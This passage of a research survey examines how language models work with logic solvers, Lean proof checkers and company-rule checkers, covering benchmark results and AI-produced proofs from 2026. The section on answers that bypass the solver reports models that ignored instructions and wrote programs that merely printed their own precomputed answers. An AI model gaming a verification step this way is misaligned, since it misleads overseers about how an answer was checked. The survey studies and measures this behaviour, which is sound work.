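Models trained to reason before answering have removed much of this advantage. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5, on the same kind of puzzle and on planning meetings and trips. The four reasoning models did worse when they wrote formal code than when they answered in text in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task, although they could revise a program up to five times. The other two models did worse with code in 4 of 8 combinations.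 Reasoning models usually used fewer reasoning tokens when they wrote code, so the solver pipeline could still save computation.

Revision eliminated most of the programs that didn't run or found no plan. It didn't correct programs that returned a wrong plan, because these gave no error message. Most of the errors in meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as a start time entered as an end time. Each additional constraint is another chance for such an error, which helps explain why accuracy fell on larger problems even though a program did the searching.

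Tax law gives the clearest comparison across generations of models. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) had twelve models either answer directly or translate each case into Prolog facts. Experts had already written the statutes in Prolog. Some questions asked for the tax owed, and others asked whether a statement about the case was true. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

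| Model | Tax owed, text | Tax owed, solver | Yes or no, text | Yes or no, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7 | 81.3 | 85.7 | 83.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.8 | 83.3 | 93.0 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5 | 80.2 | 83.3 | 92.7 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.3 | 83.3 | 93.8 | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.9 | 87.5 | 89.7 | 85.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.3 | 87.5 | 94.9 | 86.8 |

On questions about how much tax someone owed, the solver added 72 points for GPT-4o but only 1 to 15 points for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Pro. On yes-or-no questions, every model in the table did better reasoning in text than using the solver. The solver results barely changed from GPT-4o to Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap narrowed because the models got better at reasoning in text.

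Memorization may account for part of that improvement. Kordjamshidi and colleagues found signs that the newer models had seen the test cases in training, so they changed the figures in the statutes and the cases. When the models answered yes-or-no questions involving a calculation in text, accuracy fell from 96–99 percent to 70–75 percent for the GPT-5 models and Gemini 3 Pro, and from 98 to 82 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the solver, all five models stayed at 93 percent or above. On tax owed, the solver's advantage for these models grew to 8–30 points. The correct answers to the changed cases came from running the experts' Prolog rules, which the solver pipeline also used, so any mismatch between those rules and the written statutes would count only against the text answers.

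None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 or later models, so the advantage may have shrunk further.

### When the model must write the rules too

Experts had translated the tax statutes correctly in advance, which removed much of the risk of translation errors. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) tested models without this help in *DEONTICBENCH*, a benchmark of 6,232 tasks on federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. The model receives the relevant rules and the facts of a case, and either answers in text or writes a Prolog program that encodes both the rules and the facts. They evaluated models on small subsets of deliberately hard cases, and the table shows the results for GPT-5.1. Scores for tax owed and baggage fees are percentages of correct answers. Scores for the other tasks are macro-F1, which weights both possible answers equally.

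| Task | Text | Program | Program, after seeing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 15.9 | 44.0 | 33.1 |
| Tax, yes or no | 54.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 |
| Baggage fees | 28.4 | 40.2 | 52.3 |
| Immigration appeals | 71.5 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Housing law | 18.4 | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The margins of error are wide, about 15 points in either direction on tax owed, which has only 35 hard cases. Still, no method was best on every task. The largest gains were on baggage fees, but they depended on example programs. On that task, OpenAI's o3 scored 37.8 percent when it answered in text, 18.5 percent when it wrote a program, and 90.8 percent when it wrote a program after seeing examples. Dou and colleagues didn't test whether worked examples would have helped text answers as much.

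Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show the value of having experts write the rules. With the experts' version of the statutes, the solver raised the model's score on tax owed by more than 13 points. On the hard cases in DeonticBench, where the model had to write the rules itself, it scored 41.2 percent when it answered in text and at most 21.9 percent when it used a program.

Dou and colleagues examined the cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93 percent of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In calculations of tax owed, the most common error was entering a wrong fact, such as a person's filing status. Programming bugs caused at most 7 percent of the errors, except in immigration appeals, where they caused 23 to 42 percent. Most of the failures therefore came from programs that misrepresented the law or the facts.

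When a program doesn't run, the user at least knows that it failed. Dou and colleagues count this as an abstention. They found that programs led to more abstentions, while text led to more wrong answers. In an earlier test by William Jurayj and colleagues, whose results Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 got 76 percent of tax amounts right in text and 24 percent wrong. With experts' rules and the option to abstain, it got 50 percent right and only 2 percent wrong. A tax office might prefer the second system if it has people to handle the 48 percent of cases where the system abstained.

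Experts can also write the rules for less numerical tasks. In *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026), experts' rules defined, for example, when a statement is hearsay. The model only judged whether each condition held, such as whether the speaker made the statement outside court, and a reasoning program applied the rule. Across eleven models and three fields, this did better overall than giving the model examples and asking for an answer. Part of the gain came from the reasoning program rather than from splitting the question into conditions. The model can still misjudge a condition, but a reviewer can see which one.

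### Answers that bypass the solver

A model can also defeat the purpose of the solver by working out the answer itself and writing it into the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models to write programs for scheduling, puzzles and planning. In 85 percent of them, the model began solving the problem in its reasoning before it wrote the program, despite instructions not to. This took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. Most programs then computed the answer again, so the model's earlier work merely wasted tokens.

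But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9 percent, copied at least part of the model's own answer, and 47 of them only printed it. Such a program offers no more guarantee than a chain of thought. When the model's own answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed an answer were wrong too. Of the 84 programs that did their own search in these cases, 32 percent were right. Another 37 reached the same wrong answer as the model, perhaps because the same misreading affected both the reasoning and the program, which would make the program a weak check on the reasoning.

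Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced this behavior by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders removed 97 percent of it without lowering accuracy. In a scheduling problem, for example, the model would write a program with placeholders for the meeting times, and the program would receive the real times only when it ran. Without those times, the model could not work out an answer in advance.

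In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) instead restrict what the model may write into the solver's record. The model may propose only the kinds of facts that a source text can supply, not facts that the rules are supposed to derive. In the voting example, it could propose that Ann is a member but not that Ann may vote. The system answers only if two separate translations lead to the same result, and for some tasks it also checks the facts against the source again. Li and colleagues prove that enforcing the restriction prevents the model from inserting the conclusion as a premise, but the restriction doesn't check whether a permitted fact is true. In the main legal test, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt. They tested the enforced version later, on recorded proposals.

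That test had 240 legal questions that require two to four steps, some with a missing link in the middle of the chain. The model K3 answered 84.6 percent correctly in text and 87.9 percent when it could also consult the rules. With a solver and a single translation, it reached 98.8 percent. With the full set of controls, the system answered 233 questions correctly and abstained on the other seven, which lowered the score to 97.1 percent. If Li and colleagues had fixed the design before seeing the questions, the PAC bound for a live test would put the error rate among answered questions at most at about 2 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

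The solver thus provided most of the accuracy. Compared with a single translation, the controls avoided two wrong answers but added six abstentions and used about 145,000 more tokens. With two other models, the controlled system did 7.9 points worse than the same model's best text method. Their two translations often contained the same mistake, which comparing them can't reveal. On questions about contracts, checking the source again removed 63 of the 252 wrong answers that DeepSeek's two translations had agreed on, but also 51 correct ones.

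When the controlled system abstains, the language model can answer in text instead. On medical calculations, a model called Seed answered 78 percent of the questions through the controlled system, with 92.9 percent accuracy. Letting it answer the rest in text raised accuracy over all questions from 72.5 to 90.1 percent. The text answers don't have the solver's guarantee, so users need to know which kind of answer they are getting.

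### Sending each question to the right program

A system can send each question to a logic solver or a language model, whichever suits it better, before either starts work. In *Neurosymbolic Routing for Reliable Reasoning on Resource-Constrained Edge Devices*, Sadhu, Velasquez and Chen (2026) built such a router for the Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer. It sends arithmetic, algebra and logic questions to three exact solvers and word problems to a small language model.

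To classify a question, the router reduces it to a sequence of word types, such as "command, number, operator, number" for "calculate 4 + 3". It then runs the sequence through small automata, one for each type of question. The L* algorithm learned these automata by asking the language model whether sample questions belonged to a given type, and by testing candidate automata on 40 labeled questions. Classification takes less than 0.05 milliseconds.

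Sadhu and colleagues compared the router with two systems that run the language model on every question. One writes a Python program for each question, and the other chooses among the same solvers. The table gives accuracy on 100 new questions and energy per question in milliwatt-hours.

| System | Accuracy | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Router, up to 30 tokens per word problem | 78.0% | 33.1 |
| Router, up to 512 tokens per word problem | 98.3% | 141.3 |
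| Model writes a Python program | 72.0% | 94.7 |
| Model chooses a solver | 58.7% | 75.0 |

The short version of the router was more accurate than both alternatives and used less than half the energy of either. The long version was far more accurate but used the most energy of the four, because each word problem took over two minutes. Questions that went to a solver took at most 11 milliseconds. The model that chose its own solver often failed to use the logic solver or wrote its requests in the wrong format.

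The test was easy for a router, because each type of question came from a different data set or part of one. A simple classifier and hand-written rules also sorted all 100 questions correctly, so the experiment doesn't show that the learned automata are an improvement. Translation was easy too, because the logic questions used regular sentences such as "All cats are animals", which a fixed program could convert without a language model. The logic solver answers "no" whenever it can't derive a "yes". Given only the correct voting rule and a list of members, it would correctly answer that Ann may not vote, but it would give the same answer for every adult member.

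## Systems in use: machine-checked proofs and rule checks

Outside benchmark tests, neural networks and symbolic checkers are already used together in mathematics and in company chatbots. AI companies have language models write mathematical proofs, and a proof checker tests every step. Amazon offers a service in which a solver tests whether a chatbot's answer follows from a company's written rules. Both kinds of checker reason correctly from the formal statements they are given, so most of the remaining risk is that those statements don't mean what people intended.

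### How a proof checker works

Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean, now the best-known proof checker, at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs are correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Mathematicians later adopted it, including Peter Scholze, who wanted to convince himself that a difficult result of his own was right.

In Lean, a proof is a piece of code. Suppose a file contains the correct version of the club's voting rule, and the fact that Ann may vote:

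rule: for all x, MayVote(x) ⇒ Member(x)

fact: MayVote(Ann)

Lean treats the rule as a function that takes a person and a proof that this person may vote, and returns a proof that the person is a member. Applying the rule to Ann and the fact that she may vote gives a proof of Member(Ann), and Lean only has to check that the inputs are of the right kind. If someone instead applies the rule to a proof that Ann is a member, Lean rejects the code because that input is of the wrong kind.

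A long proof consists of many such applications, one inside another, and a program called the kernel checks them all. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. It doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search program or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. Errors don't accumulate over the steps as they do with learned rules, so a proof of a million steps is as reliable as one of ten.

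This makes a low success rate tolerable. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a model's proofs is correct. With a sound checker, the model can keep trying until a proof passes, and that proof will be correct. A learned judge that accepts 1 percent of wrong proofs would let through about ten wrong proofs for every correct one. *Position* (2026), a paper on certified correctness, likewise states that the guarantee holds when a sound kernel checks a language model's output, but that soundness is only probabilistic when a learned judge does the checking.

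### From AlphaProof to the proofs of 2026

AlphaProof searches for proofs inside Lean. Its neural network proposes a step, and Lean either rejects it or returns the goals that remain to be proved. Monte Carlo tree search, which the game planners also used, decides which partial proofs to extend. The network can also propose a lemma, an intermediate theorem that may help with other problems. Chiatti and colleagues place AlphaProof in a line of systems that began with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. The rules of Go limit what AlphaGo's network can do, much as Lean limits AlphaProof's network.

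In May 2026, a later DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, settled nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It fully formalized its proofs in Lean, according to *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* by the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson.

The most famous results of the following autumn appeared instead as papers in ordinary mathematical language, accompanied by Lean versions. One settled VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. A polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the determinant of an n-by-n grid, but Valiant conjectured that this is not true of the permanent.

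Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day in November. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof shows the number of operations must grow at least as fast as e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3). OpenAI's proof gives the same form of bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than every polynomial but are far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method.

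An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the company's proof, wrote a 70-page paper and produced the Lean version, which has about 73,000 lines in 324 files. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation, but no mathematician had checked the proof when it came out. Aaronson thinks the Lean versions are stronger evidence of correctness than journals normally require.

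OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released in October, shows how important the formal version of a proof can be. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, it is NP-hard to find even a slightly better approximation than standard methods give. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. It cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and Moshkovitz had to ask a language model to gather the key claims about one component, which were scattered throughout the text. Experts reading the paper on their own would have needed a long time to decide whether to believe it, but the Lean certificate was available at once.

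By comparison, three computer scientists posted an algorithm in November for finding minimum spanning trees (the links that connect all the points of a network with the smallest total weight). GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas, and the researchers then verified the argument themselves and simplified it. Readers can follow the proof, but it took experts' time to produce.

OpenAI used a very large search to find a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's researchers started on September 1 and that about 10,000 agents found the proof within 88 hours. It shows that a solution can develop a singularity, a point where it breaks down, in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the cost in the millions of dollars. OpenAI describes the accompanying Lean files as formalizations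 of the results in its paper, which suggests that the informal argument came first.

### A proved theorem with a different text

When a model turns a written proof into Lean, it may change the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's approval therefore confirmed the claim but not the text that the model was supposed to translate.

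Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes files. One lemma in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the given function, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5. The functions involved have derivatives of every order, so the weaker estimate can still serve the overall proof. Another bound differs in both form and proof. They accept that Lean establishes the main theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the paper needs its own review because its lemmas and intermediate arguments could be wrong even though the theorem is correct.

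They also argue that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. In general, resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. This limit applies to translating all possible texts, so people or models may still translate a particular paper correctly.

### What the kernel takes for granted

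Somebody has to check which axioms (statements accepted without proof) a Lean proof uses, even when there is no written proof to compare it with. Ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on three standard axioms, but a file can add more. If a file added the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as an axiom, the kernel would accept a one-line "proof" of it. Lean also provides a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps that the writer means to fill later.

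The level of checking a proof needs depends on its source. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes between proofs that users wrote themselves, proofs from people they trust, and proofs from someone who may be trying to trick them. For untrusted proofs, Lean offers a tool called Comparator. The user supplies the intended statement and a list of permitted axioms. According to the documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a successful check means that the submission proves that exact statement, uses only the permitted axioms and passes the kernel. This holds only if the user has not compiled the submission beforehand, because its code could have altered the file that contains the intended statement.

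Mathematicians applied checks like these to the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. On the same day, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The formal statement was also easy to trust because it is a few lines long and comes from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check carefully.

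Sutherland ran the proof through checkers that other programmers had written independently of Lean's kernel. One took about 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another just over three minutes on 64. By the end of the month, six checkers had accepted the proof, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Using several checkers is worthwhile because kernels can have bugs. In August 2026, Lean's developers published an account of one that affected soundness. Independently written programs are unlikely to share a programming mistake, although they could share a flaw in the logic they all implement.

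### Misstated theorems

More checkers don't help if the formal statement is wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a small example. Fermat's last theorem is about positive whole numbers, and a careless formal version might read

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. People would notice the mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the file required n to be both at least 3 and less than 2, no n would qualify, so the statement would be trivially true and Lean would accept a short proof.

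Several releases in 2026 had formal theorems that fell short of the published ones. OpenAI's October release contained 722 papers, and Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of these, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Xena's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. A reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume, wrongly, that Lean has checked its main theorem.

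In OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one the company announced, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). Anthropic also refuted the hypothesis and disclosed that AI models had compared its Lean proof with the printed one. The kernel's guarantee doesn't cover that comparison, because it is a learned judgment.

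Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib lacks. The company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. According to the Xena post, nobody its author had met claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups in the list. The strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This evidence doesn't rule out an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

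### Checking answers against company rules

Companies' written policies are less precise than mathematics, but they contain explicit rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how Amazon Web Services checks chatbot answers against such policies in a service called Automated Reasoning checks.

The service first has a language model translate a policy document into logical rules. The company's experts can inspect the rules in simplified English, test them on examples and correct them, though this review is optional. When a chatbot gives an answer, three language models separately translate it into premises and a conclusion. A solver compares the translations, which by default must all agree. The solver then labels the answer "Valid" if the rules and premises imply the conclusion, "Invalid" if they contradict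 it, and "Satisfiable" if they leave it open. Other labels cover answers that the models can't translate or translate in conflicting ways.

In the paper's example, a senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter a park in the low season. A chatbot answers no, but the visitor can get in by using credit, which the park sells at 60 cents per dollar. The low-season price is $37.50. Without credit, admission costs $35.75 after a 40 percent senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10 percent tax. Using credit lowers the discount to 25 percent, which raises the price before tax to $38.125, but the visitor can pay $15 of this with credit that costs $9 and the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is about $35.34. The service returned "Satisfiable" and showed this way of getting in, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

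An and colleagues tested the service on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 followed from the rules. They compared it with language models that judged the statements directly.

| Method | Correct approvals (of 1,131) | Wrong approvals (of 558) | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service, three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 5.6% |
| Service, one translation | 317 | 27 | 7.8% |
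| Three language models as judges, all agree | 366 | 30 | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 7.3% |

An and colleagues report a soundness of 99.4 percent, which meets their target of 99 percent. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals, here 10 of 1,689. By this definition, a service that approved nothing would score 100 percent. The last column is more useful to someone who has received an approval, because it gives the share of approvals that were wrong, about one in 18. The solver's inferences are sound in the classical sense, so these errors must come from the translations or the rules. Requiring three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but also 148 correct ones.

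The tradeoff is that the service is incomplete, approving only 15 percent of the statements that followed from the rules. The comparison groups all its other verdicts together, so it doesn't show how many of the rest the service called invalid and how many it left undecided. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 55 percent of the statements that followed, and the share of its approvals that were wrong was only slightly higher than the service's, a difference that could be chance. But the service made about a fifth as many wrong approvals, which is a clear advantage for a company that mainly wants to avoid them.

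The reliability of an approval also depends on how often the chatbot's statements follow from the rules. If 95 percent do, the same error rates imply that about 99.4 percent of approvals are right. If only half do, the figure falls to about 89 percent. All of these measurements come from a team of mostly Amazon employees, and there seem to be no independent tests.

In December 2026, Amazon extended the idea from answers to actions with Greenlight, a service that blocks an AI agent's requests to other software if they break a company's rules (Pogorelec, 2026, *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*). Matt Garman, who heads Amazon Web Services, justified it with the compounding-error argument. He said an agent that errs on 0.1 percent of steps would complete 1,000 steps correctly only about 35 percent of the time (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’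 AI agents*). Under that argument's assumptions, the figure is 37 percent. But Greenlight doesn't correct mistakes in actions the rules permit. An agent could obey every rule on spending and still book a flight to the wrong city, so the service limits the harm from some errors without making the whole task 99 percent reliable.

### Selection and exact definitions

The public record doesn't show how often AI systems fail to find proofs, because companies mostly publish successes. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that after an earlier set of results from OpenAI, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that "we did try other major problems without success". Selective publication doesn't make a formally proved theorem less certain, since the kernel applies the same test however many attempts were made, but it does matter for proofs without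 a formal version. OpenAI withdrew three papers with such proofs from its October release because of a sign error.

A proof checker also can't assess whether a result is new or important. Novaknown reports that 14 of the 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems tracked by the mathematician Terence Tao were already in earlier papers. Erdős problems are also an unusual sample of mathematics. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that mathematicians are studying what makes them distinctive, to learn how far AI's success with them will extend to the rest of the field.

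Outside mathematics, the larger obstacle is that premises are rarely exact. Mathematicians can define a prime number once and use that definition in every proof. A park can likewise make it true by rule that a senior is anyone over 65. But no definition can make it true that people take revenge when someone insults their friends. If a file includes this as an axiom, along with the fact that Bob insulted Sue's friend, Lean will correctly derive that Sue takes revenge on Bob, even if Sue has forgiven him. Finding out how often such conclusions are wrong requires comparing the rule with what people do.
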